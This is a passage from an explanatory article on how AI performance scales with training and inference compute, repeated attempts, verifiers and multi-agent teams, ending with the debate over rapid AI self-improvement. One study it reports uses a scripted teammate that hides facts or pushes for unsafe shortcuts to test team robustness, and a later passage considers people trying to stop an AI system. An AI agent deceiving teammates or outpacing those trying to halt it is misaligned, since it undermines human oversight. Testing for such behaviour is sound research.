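The total falls by only about 6 per cent, but the avoidable part falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. So on this formula it takes a hundredfold increase in compute, not a millionfold one, to halve the errors that a better model could avoid. No amount of compute could halve the total, because the floor makes up most of it. (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the constants in 2024 and got different values, but with theirs a hundredfold increase still cuts the avoidable loss by slightly more than half.)

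Ord's millionfold figure therefore makes the returns look worse than they probably are. But each halving still takes a hundred times as much compute, so two halvings take 10,000 times as much and three take a million. These laws could also stop holding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes them as regularities that researchers have measured in controlled families of experiments, not universal physical laws.

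### Why a small fall in error can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose only one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, such as the final answer to a long calculation. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, the loss on that token falls by 4.5. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2 per cent of Chinchilla's total. Someone looking only at the loss would hardly notice that the model had learned to do the calculation.

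Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes about 5 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step it finishes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent.

Ord accepts that the gains people noticed were much larger than the change in loss suggests. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the model before, and Ord calls the improvement in generality spectacular. OpenAI then trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but, according to press reports, found the results disappointing. Ord thinks the curve had a kink at that point, but acknowledges that this is hard to measure and that others disagree.

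A modest result is roughly what the formula predicts. With Hoffmann's constants, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss, and a hundredfold increase removes 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working, though it does show how much a developer may have to spend to produce an improvement that users notice.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

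Since 2024 much of the progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Progress has also been faster than before. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

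That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training, because reasoning models also write much more before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to separate the two effects using OpenAI's benchmark data. Increasing inference compute 100-fold improved results by about as much as increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold.

Developers could afford such large increases only because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If a developer spends one unit of compute on reinforcement learning for every 10,000 on pre-training, multiplying the reinforcement learning by 10,000 only doubles the total compute. Multiplying it by 10,000 again would make the new total about 5,000 times larger. Ord concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will have to come from models writing more tokens per task, which makes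 them more expensive to use.

A reply published by Epoch AI agrees that more inference often looks like the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it points out that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since the early models Ord studied. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

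This last point limits how far Ord's exchange rate can reach. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, there is no amount of inference compute to compare the training with. The size of the problem also can't be judged from benchmark averages, which mix tasks that were out of reach with tasks that only needed more time. (Whether reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a model's answers is a separate dispute.)

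### Longer work or more attempts

An AI system can use inference compute for one long piece of work or for many separate attempts. For example, suppose the task is to guess a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Someone who learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower can always find it within ten guesses. If a thousand people each guess once at random, without hearing the others' guesses, the chance that at least one is right is only 63 per cent.

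The long approach is better here because each guess builds on what the earlier ones revealed. Without the hints, the long approach would lose most of this advantage, and the thousand people would finish sooner. Parallel attempts also help when a model tends to commit early to a bad idea, because a new attempt may start with a different one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how larger token budgets affect performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million tokens, this rose to about 14 hours. Models could therefore complete tasks seven times as long with twenty times the compute. At this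 rate, doubling the task length takes about three times the compute.

Some tasks can't be completed with a small number of tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Running many attempts of 2.5 million tokens would not have helped, since each would have run out of tokens long before the end.

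The returns vary greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets well beyond the usual ones. When a run became too long for the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The average gains were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
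|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, the usual budget was tiny, and hundreds of times as many tokens still added almost nothing.

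AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, for instance by running a program. McFadyen and colleagues found some direct support for this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its score by 25.2 points if it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points if it was not.

They also found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts worked best for questions that need no tools, and worst for tasks such as repairing a program. That makes sense, because a model that has spent two hours learning how a program works loses all that knowledge when it starts again.

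Long runs can also stall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents running on a small open model a machine learning task with a maximum score of 100. The average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Running two separate 6-hour agents and keeping the better result would have been a much better use of the time. The task, as well as the model, probably explains the difference from AISI's results. The cybersecurity tasks had a definite end that short runs couldn't reach, while these agents already had an answer and needed to improve it.

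Newer models also get more out of large token budgets. AISI found that, over the past year, the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete grew about 60 per cent faster when measured with 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to models solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. Efficiency improved less consistently. Better training therefore makes inference compute more useful, and an estimate of the returns to inference based on one generation may be too low for the next.

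### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one success, a thousand have a 63 per cent chance and three thousand have a 95 per cent chance. An operator who can run thousands of copies can turn a very unlikely success into a likely one without improving the model.

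The formula gives the wrong answer when applied to an average success rate over different problems. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test, and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 10 per cent. Putting 10 per cent into the formula with 20 attempts gives 88 per cent, but the true figure is 49 per cent, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible half. Roberts and colleagues note that this mistake can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts but never understate it.

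### The best of many attempts

Many tasks don't simply succeed or fail. A program can be faster or slower, and a design can be stronger or weaker. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of *N* attempts is then roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

The square root comes from the shape of the bell curve. The best of *N* attempts will usually be near the score that each attempt has a 1-in-*N* chance of exceeding. The chance of scoring more than *x* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*x*²/2). Setting this equal to 1/*N* and solving for *x* gives √(2 ln *N*).

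The approximation is somewhat too high at practical values of *N*, so the table also gives accurate figures.

| Attempts | Gain over the mean | Gain by the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 4.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 5.3σ |

The first hundred attempts bring a gain of 2.5σ, but roughly doubling that gain takes a million attempts. Miles's simulation of human groups shows the same pattern.

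Wang and colleagues tested this arithmetic on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for AI chips, formalising mathematics and exploiting flaws in a browser. They ran about 100 independent agents on each task. Fifty agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 achieved. On the machine learning task, individual agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of ten should score about 70, and the measured score was 69.1.

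The bell curve fits other tasks badly. On a problem of placing advertisements, agents averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, which would put the best of 100 at about 107, above the maximum score of 100. Much of the variation came from runs that failed badly, and avoiding failures doesn't raise the best score. The curve underestimated the best score when agents formalised a proof of Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. It predicted about 15, but the best of 100 scored 19.0, because most agents got almost nowhere while a few did much better.

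In a field where a few attempts are far better than the rest, the gains from trying many times can therefore last longer than the table suggests. Scientific discovery may be such a field, but a few tasks scored from 0 to 100 aren't enough to show whether it is.

### Finding the successful attempt

All these gains depend on a verifier, a procedure that reliably scores each candidate answer. If only one of a thousand attempts is a correct proof and nobody can tell which, picking one at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the same as making a single attempt.

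A slightly unreliable verifier can cancel most of the benefit of making more attempts. Suppose a model is right in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. A thousand attempts will yield, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. An accepted answer has only about a 9 per cent chance of being right, and running a million attempts doesn't change that.

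If a verifier gives graded scores that have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring candidate is only ρ times the figure in the table. With a correlation of 0.5, a million attempts gain about 2.4σ, slightly less than a hundred attempts gain with a perfect verifier. Nobody can measure the quality of a business strategy until years later, so ρ may be low, and spending on better judgement would then help more than spending on more proposals.

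Majority voting can replace a verifier in some cases. According to Ord, when OpenAI tested a preview version of its o3 model on visual puzzles, the model made 1,024 separate attempts at each and gave its most common answer. It wrote as much text per puzzle as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, although Ord's ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in a couple of minutes. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it will usually fail when the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each attempt.

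Published scores can hide this problem. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a run without feedback earned credit if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed that answer. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

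Repeated attempts work well in mathematics and programming because a proof checker or test suite can check thousands of candidate solutions with little computing power. An AI system may therefore be far ahead of human organisations in these fields but only slightly ahead, or behind, in fields without a good test.

### Trading training for inference

In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured how far training and search during play could replace one another in Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained programs of different sizes and let them search through possible moves before each turn. More search made a program stronger. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

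This historical result concerns small boards and a game with perfect rules. Ord gives a rougher estimate for language models in the 80,000 Hours interview. If a developer skips a tenfold increase in pre-training and seeks the same improvement through inference, each use of the model needs about ten times as much computing power. For reinforcement learning, Ord estimates that a hundredfold increase in training is worth only a tenfold increase in inference.

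Even at a rate of ten to one, the choice between more training and more inference depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose a developer can either increase a $100 million training run to $1 billion, or keep the smaller model and raise the cost of each task from $1 to $10. The larger model would have about 3.2 times as many weights, so each task would cost about $3.20. The extra $900 million of training would then pay for itself after about 130 million tasks. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a laboratory with ten important problems to solve would be much better off spending the extra $90 on inference.

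The owner of a model can therefore concentrate a large amount of computing power on a single task during inference, without first building a better model. A government or company might use a million times the usual amount on a task that matters greatly to it. Performance may not improve in proportion, as the best-of-*N* table shows, but the improvement is available immediately.

Developers can also plan for repeated attempts when they train a model. Roberts and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of compute and gave each the same amount of compute for answering. One model had 901 million weights and could make about one attempt per question. Another, with only 37 million weights but trained on roughly 25 times as much text, could make about 27. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the small model got at least one right answer 57.9 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent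 for the large one.

Like similar tests, it counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. All the models were also tiny by current standards. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its simplified mathematical model, extra inference beats extra training when the judge that picks the answer is good and the task is fairly easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. There may be no good substitute for a better model on the hardest problems, where a single system might surpass every organisation.

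### The falling cost of a fixed result

Ord's criticism also concerns the cost of inference. Suppose a model able to transform the economy would need 10,000 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. If developers can get that ability only through inference, each use will cost 10,000 times as much. An AI worker that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and very few firms would replace people with it.

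But the cost of achieving the same result has been falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

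If its cost fell 13-fold a year, a $10,000-an-hour worker would cost $1 an hour after about three and a half years. It could take longer, because the decline slows as a performance level ages. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold a year when a level was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

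Benchmark prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work. One reader of the article pointed out that a firm also pays for failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Another suggested that investors were subsidising the prices. Both points are reasonable, but a subsidy is unlikely to explain most of a 725-fold fall.

According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance fell quickly, but the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because users moved to larger models and longer reasoning.

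Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI has improved only because people spend more on each task. It set different limits on cost and measured how quickly the length of tasks that AI could complete was growing. The length doubled about every three months under every limit. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which weakens the analysis, but it is still good evidence that recent progress has not come mainly from spending more to run the models.

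Ord's case has held up better as a description of the returns to compute at any one time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that steady gains are coming from exponential growth in inputs, which can't continue forever. The falling price of matching earlier results is consistent with this, but it means that the same budget buys more each year, because developers find better methods as well as adding compute. The benefit is modest if it comes only from repeated attempts. A thirteenfold fall in price turns 100 attempts into 1,300, which adds only about 0.8σ to the best result.

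### Better attempts and more attempts

Better training raises the mean, so it improves every attempt. Suppose a new model's average result is 2.5σ better than the old model's, with the same spread. One attempt by the new model is then, on average, as good as the best of 100 by the old one. The best of 100 attempts by the new model is about 5σ above the old average, slightly better than the old model's best in a million.

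Wang and colleagues' results on the Carleson proof are a real case of this. A single agent running on GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, scored higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents running on the small open model. GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little between runs, so running it again added little. However, the small model is much cheaper, and on some tasks groups of its agents that shared findings did better than GPT-5.6-sol for the same money.

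A human organisation can hire more people, select them more carefully and train them, but it can't make all its engineers 2.5 standard deviations better at engineering. An AI developer can improve every copy of a model at once by replacing its weights. Firms that rent the model get the same improvement, which is one reason a better model doesn't automatically put its developer ahead of everyone else.

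Training a better model takes months and a lot of money, and it has to happen before the problem arises. Once a system is running with fixed weights and faces a deadline, its operator can only give it more time or more copies. A single AI system is therefore more like an organisation over a few days than over a few years.

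## How much does each added AI agent contribute?

An operator can run more copies of a finished model and let them share what they find, unlike the independent attempts in the best-of-*N* formula. To measure what sharing adds, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same total computing power. Otherwise the team may do better only because it uses more, as may have happened when Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent.

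### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, instructions and compute the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their results, agents under a coordinator, agents that talked directly to each other, and agents that had a coordinator and also talked directly to each other.

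A team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate pieces. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, agents working separately scored 70 per cent lower than a single agent, and every other kind of team scored at least 39 per cent lower. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2 per cent higher. These are relative changes, so a single agent's score of 40 out of 100 would rise to 72 with the 80.8 per cent gain and fall to 12 with the 70 per cent loss.

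The fixed budget explains much of the harm. Suppose a task comes with 100,000 tokens, and an agent needs 15,000 of them to learn how its tools work. A lone agent has 85,000 left for the task. Five agents with 20,000 each have 25,000 left between them, and they must use some of those to read one another's messages. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that teams lost more on tasks with many tools.

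Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already scored above about 45 per cent. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that scores 80 out of 100 can't improve by more than 25 per cent. That limit doesn't explain why teams did worse instead of just gaining less, which Kim and colleagues attribute to coordination overhead that outweighed the small remaining room for improvement. The 45 per cent threshold is not a general property of AI agents, because harder questions could push the same agent below it.

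The study's formula for predicting performance fits loosely, accounting for about 37 per cent of the variation between configurations. It was much better at choosing between team structures, picking the best one in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing. The study is therefore a decent guide to which kind of team suits a task, but its estimates of how much the team will gain are poor. It also dates from before developers had done much to train agents to work together.

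### Effective team size

Some teams gain little because their members all make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard way to measure this. Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity, each estimate has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the estimates contains *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average:

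(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of independent agents who would supply as much evidence as the team:

effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With 30 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective size is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

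| Correlation | 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit on a team's effective size disappears if the correlation between agents falls as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assume that the correlation is ρ = *cN*^−β, where *N* is the number of agents. If β is zero, the correlation stays constant and the limit is 1/*c*. If β is 0.25, the effective size of a large team grows with the fourth root of the number of agents, so doubling the effective size takes 16 times as many agents.

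The experiment used teams of up to 30 copies of a small open model. Each agent answered a question alone, then twice read the other agents' answers and revised its own. In one control condition, agents saw only their own previous answer. In another, they saw answers to unrelated questions.

After 30 agents debated mathematical word problems, their answers had about as much variety as those of 1.8 independent agents. When agents only reconsidered their own work, their answers kept as much variety as those of about six independent agents. Measured agreement between agents rose from 0.51 before the debate to 0.78 after it, consistent with each round of revision removing a third of the remaining disagreement. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already 0.97 before the agents saw each other's answers, so debate had almost no variety left to remove.

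Most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from having a second try. Debating agents corrected more answers than they changed from right to wrong, but reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while reading the other agents' answers changed it by at most 3. On the word problems, agents did about as well after seeing answers to unrelated questions as after seeing their own earlier answers.

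Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models from different developers got past the ceiling. Having agents communicate less, or with fewer other agents, did not. Mixing helps because it lowers the average correlation between agents. Suppose 30 agents run on three different models, ten on each, with a correlation of 0.5 between copies of the same model and 0.1 between different models. The average correlation across all pairs is then about 0.22, and the effective team size is 4, compared with 1.9 if all 30 ran on the same model.

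Low variety does no harm when 30 agents agree because the question is easy and they are all right. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also looked at whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, and found a hard limit there too, even without discussion. Copies of a model mostly get the same questions wrong. Most of the models they tested were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and stronger models may behave differently.

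Effective team size also applies only when agents answer the same question. Thirty agents that write thirty different parts of a program do thirty agents' worth of writing, however similar their habits are. The formula applies again when they review one another's code.

### Small teams that share discoveries

Wang and colleagues also gave their 12 tasks to teams of agents, which had 12 hours and a program that scored every attempt. Each agent had its own workspace and shared a forum with its teammates. The teams had no manager or fixed roles. A team's score was the best result any member achieved.

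The researchers ran 100 agents as lone agents, as ten teams of ten and, on four of the 12 tasks, as a single team of 100. The ten teams did better than the lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best score was 27 per cent higher on average across all 12. They also beat the single team on all four of its tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent. The largest gain came on the proof of Carleson's theorem, where the best team of ten scored 54.8 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

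Their machine learning task shows why the small teams won. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, against 52.1 and 11.8 for a lone agent. Selection adds about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 lone agents but only 1.5 with ten teams, so the best lone agent should score about 82 and the best team about 92. A team of 100 has only one draw, so it gets no benefit from selection and has to win on its average alone. (In practice the teams' lead over lone agents was 17 per cent, slightly more than the 13 per cent this calculation predicts. The same method predicted the wrong winner on 3 of the 12 tasks.)

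Sharing results improved scores even without picking the best team. On that task, a team of ten agents averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately for the same time scored 69.1. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on 8 of the 12 tasks. Agents posted what they had tried and whether it had worked, so their teammates could build on successes and avoid repeating failures.

The same habit seems to hurt large teams. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. When the researchers increased a team from 64 agents to 100, its score fell on all four tasks, and on two of them the larger team did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

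That decline is less certain than the small teams' success, because the researchers ran only one to five teams of each larger size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have lost track of useful older ones. A better archive might have let the large teams keep improving.

The gains also depended on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, teams helped less on tasks the model already did well alone, but still helped clearly on the hard ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding about strong single agents, although here the extra agents mostly stopped helping rather than doing harm.

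### Is a coordinator worth having?

The two studies found different effects from adding a manager. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold by catching mistakes before combining the results. Wang and colleagues had one agent in each team of ten assign the work and collect reports. These teams did worse than teams without a manager on all three tasks compared, and also worse than ten agents working alone. On the task of tracing the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams that had only a forum.

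Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. An agent that analyses a company's accounts can't easily tell whether its answer is right, so a second check is valuable. In the 12-hour tasks, every agent could run the scoring program itself, so a manager had little to add as a checker. Workers under a manager also lost time waiting for instructions. Because they never heard from each other, the experiment doesn't show whether the manager or the loss of the forum caused the worse results.

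A third design separates these jobs. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, had agents plan routes for robots that shared a floor, with each agent responsible for a few robots. In every round, it worked like this:

1. Each agent receives the current plan and a list of the collisions between its robots and the others'.
2. The agents search for better routes at the same time, without talking.
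3. A coordinator scores each proposal against the whole plan and accepts a set of proposals that work together.

A team of three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent that planned for all the robots. The team rarely avoided collisions without the information about other agents' robots. The coordinator only checks and merges proposals. It doesn't decide what the workers should try, and they don't rely on it to pass ideas between them. This suggests that checking was also the useful part of the coordinator's job in the study by Kim and colleagues.

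A team also needs members who can deal with each other's mistakes. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 18 models in teams of two to five and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time when its teammates behaved well. Astra's success rate fell to 76.5 per cent when a scripted teammate caused trouble, for instance by hiding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. All 18 models lost between 20 and 47 points, and models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates.

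This weakness matters more in large teams. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a problem, the chance of at least one problem is about 5 per cent in a team of five and about 63 per cent in a team of 100.

### How much sooner does a team finish?

Adding agents can also produce the same result sooner, but the time saved depends on the slowest part of the work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, defines the ideal speed-up as the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it takes in parallel. Suppose a lead agent sends out ten helpers, nine of which take 5 minutes and one of which takes 30. The work would take 75 minutes in sequence but only 30 in parallel, so ten helpers make it only 2.5 times as fast. Adding ten more helpers with short jobs would not produce the answer any sooner.

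Measured speed-ups can be turned into the parallelisation exponent λ that economists use for human researchers:

λ = ln(speed-up) / ln(ratio of team sizes)

If ten agents finish four times as fast as one, λ is about 0.6. In a larger version of the routing task, Ilin and Richtárik found that six agents finished the search about twice as fast as one, which implies a λ of about 0.39.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run machine learning experiments and estimates how many rounds of work they would need to reach a given quality if all their members worked at once. A team of two would need about 26 rounds, a team of four about 10 and a team of nine about 8. Going from two to nine agents would make the work 3.25 times as fast, for a λ of 0.78, but the first two added agents account for about 16 of the 18 rounds saved. Going from four to nine gives a λ of only about 0.28, so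 no single exponent describes the whole range.

Hardware limited these teams as well. When *AutoScientists* spread the experiments over four chips instead of one, they ran 2.18 times as fast. The experiments took only a few minutes, and the agents' thinking between them took as long as before.

Anthropic found something similar with larger teams. According to Understanding AI, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. A team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

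Ord has estimated λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 0.5 to 0.7, which he considers closely in line with economists' estimates for human teams. At 0.5, 100 agents finish 10 times as fast as one and each result costs 10 times as much, while at 0.7 they finish 25 times as fast and each result costs 4 times as much. If the relationship held for 10,000 agents, an 88-hour run like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would match one to six years of work by a single agent.

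Copies of an AI model therefore seem to lose about as much by working in parallel as people do, which is surprising because the copies share all their training. However, the exponent λ does not measure how quickly workers can be added or dropped. An AI operator can start 100 agents within minutes and stop paying for them when the job ends, so with the same λ it can still expand much faster than a firm that has to hire.

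Adding agents can raise the total cost of a result even when each agent uses fewer tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But total token use rose with every increase in team size, even though the application was the same. Tokens per agent mostly measure how busy each agent is, and a customer paying for the application would care about the total.

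### Can a team do what one agent never could?

A study that Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 September 2026 is evidence that adding agents can make new results possible, not just produce the same results sooner. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than lone agents on some benchmarks even when the lone agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

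A lone agent could fail at such a task however long it runs. It may commit to a bad approach, or its context window may fill up, forcing it to work from summaries that omit something important. A team can pursue several approaches and keep the details of each in a different context. This could also explain why a hundred separate attempts at the Carleson proof fell far short of what one good team achieved. These are only a few tasks, though, and a better model might finish them alone.

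OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credits the Navier–Stokes result mostly to the model. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wouldn't attribute even 10 per cent of it to the use of many agents. He also had no evidence that the result required 10,000 agents. A run with 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but testing this would have been too expensive.

Brown is well placed to know, but his answer doesn't settle how much the team contributed. If a single agent would have needed years, there would be no result in 2026 without the team. For anyone competing against the AI system or trying to stop it, a result that arrives years late is much the same as no result. The distinction between speed and ability matters most for problems that no number of agents could solve in a realistic time.

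### From a hundred agents to a billion

These results now figure in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. If AI systems can do AI research, each software improvement lets the same chips run more of these systems, which can then make the next improvement. How fast this cycle runs depends partly on how much the additional systems contribute.

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that added AI agents will contribute much less than the best-known models assume. He thinks more agents are useful mainly for speed, and that the gains from adding them shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. He concludes that even a billion copies of today's AI systems would struggle to make the conceptual breakthroughs he expects self-improvement to need.

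Naam points out that "diminishing returns" covers very different cases. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. If the returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in input adds a fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse.

When agents make independent attempts at a single problem and only the best is kept (best-of-*N* selection), each added agent contributes less than the one before. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a billion is on average only about 3.5 standard deviations better than the best of a hundred.

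He contrasts this with two models of AI research. In the first, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. The second comes from a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. In it, doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This is equivalent to an exponent of 1.38, higher than any of the estimates for people or AI teams. But if "effective" labour includes better researchers as well as more of them, the figure isn't directly comparable with estimates for identical copies.

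The assumptions look very different when extended to a billion agents:

| Assumption | Exponent | Speed with 100 agents | Speed with 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, low estimate | 0.5 | 10 times | 32,000 times |
| Ord, high estimate | 0.7 | 25 times | 2 million times |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 100 times | 1 billion times |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.38 | 570 times | 2.6 trillion times |

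The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 57 at 100 agents and about 80 million at a billion. Even the two ends of Ord's range, which are close together at 100 agents, differ by a factor of 63 at a billion. The experiments cover a hundredfold range of team sizes, and the extrapolation extends it by another factor of ten million. In *AutoScientists*, the exponent changed between four agents and nine. Nobody can predict what a billion agents would do from such curves, and this applies to Naam's pessimistic curves as much as to the optimistic ones.

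Another problem is that the curves Naam cites measure how well teams solve hard problems, while the models he criticises are about how fast research proceeds. A score out of 100 has to level off, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues two teams of 50 reached the maximum on one task. The pace of research has no such ceiling. Naam accepts that adding agents increases speed, which is enough for those models as long as the next improvement is within the agents' ability. His argument is strongest if the next improvement is beyond their ability.

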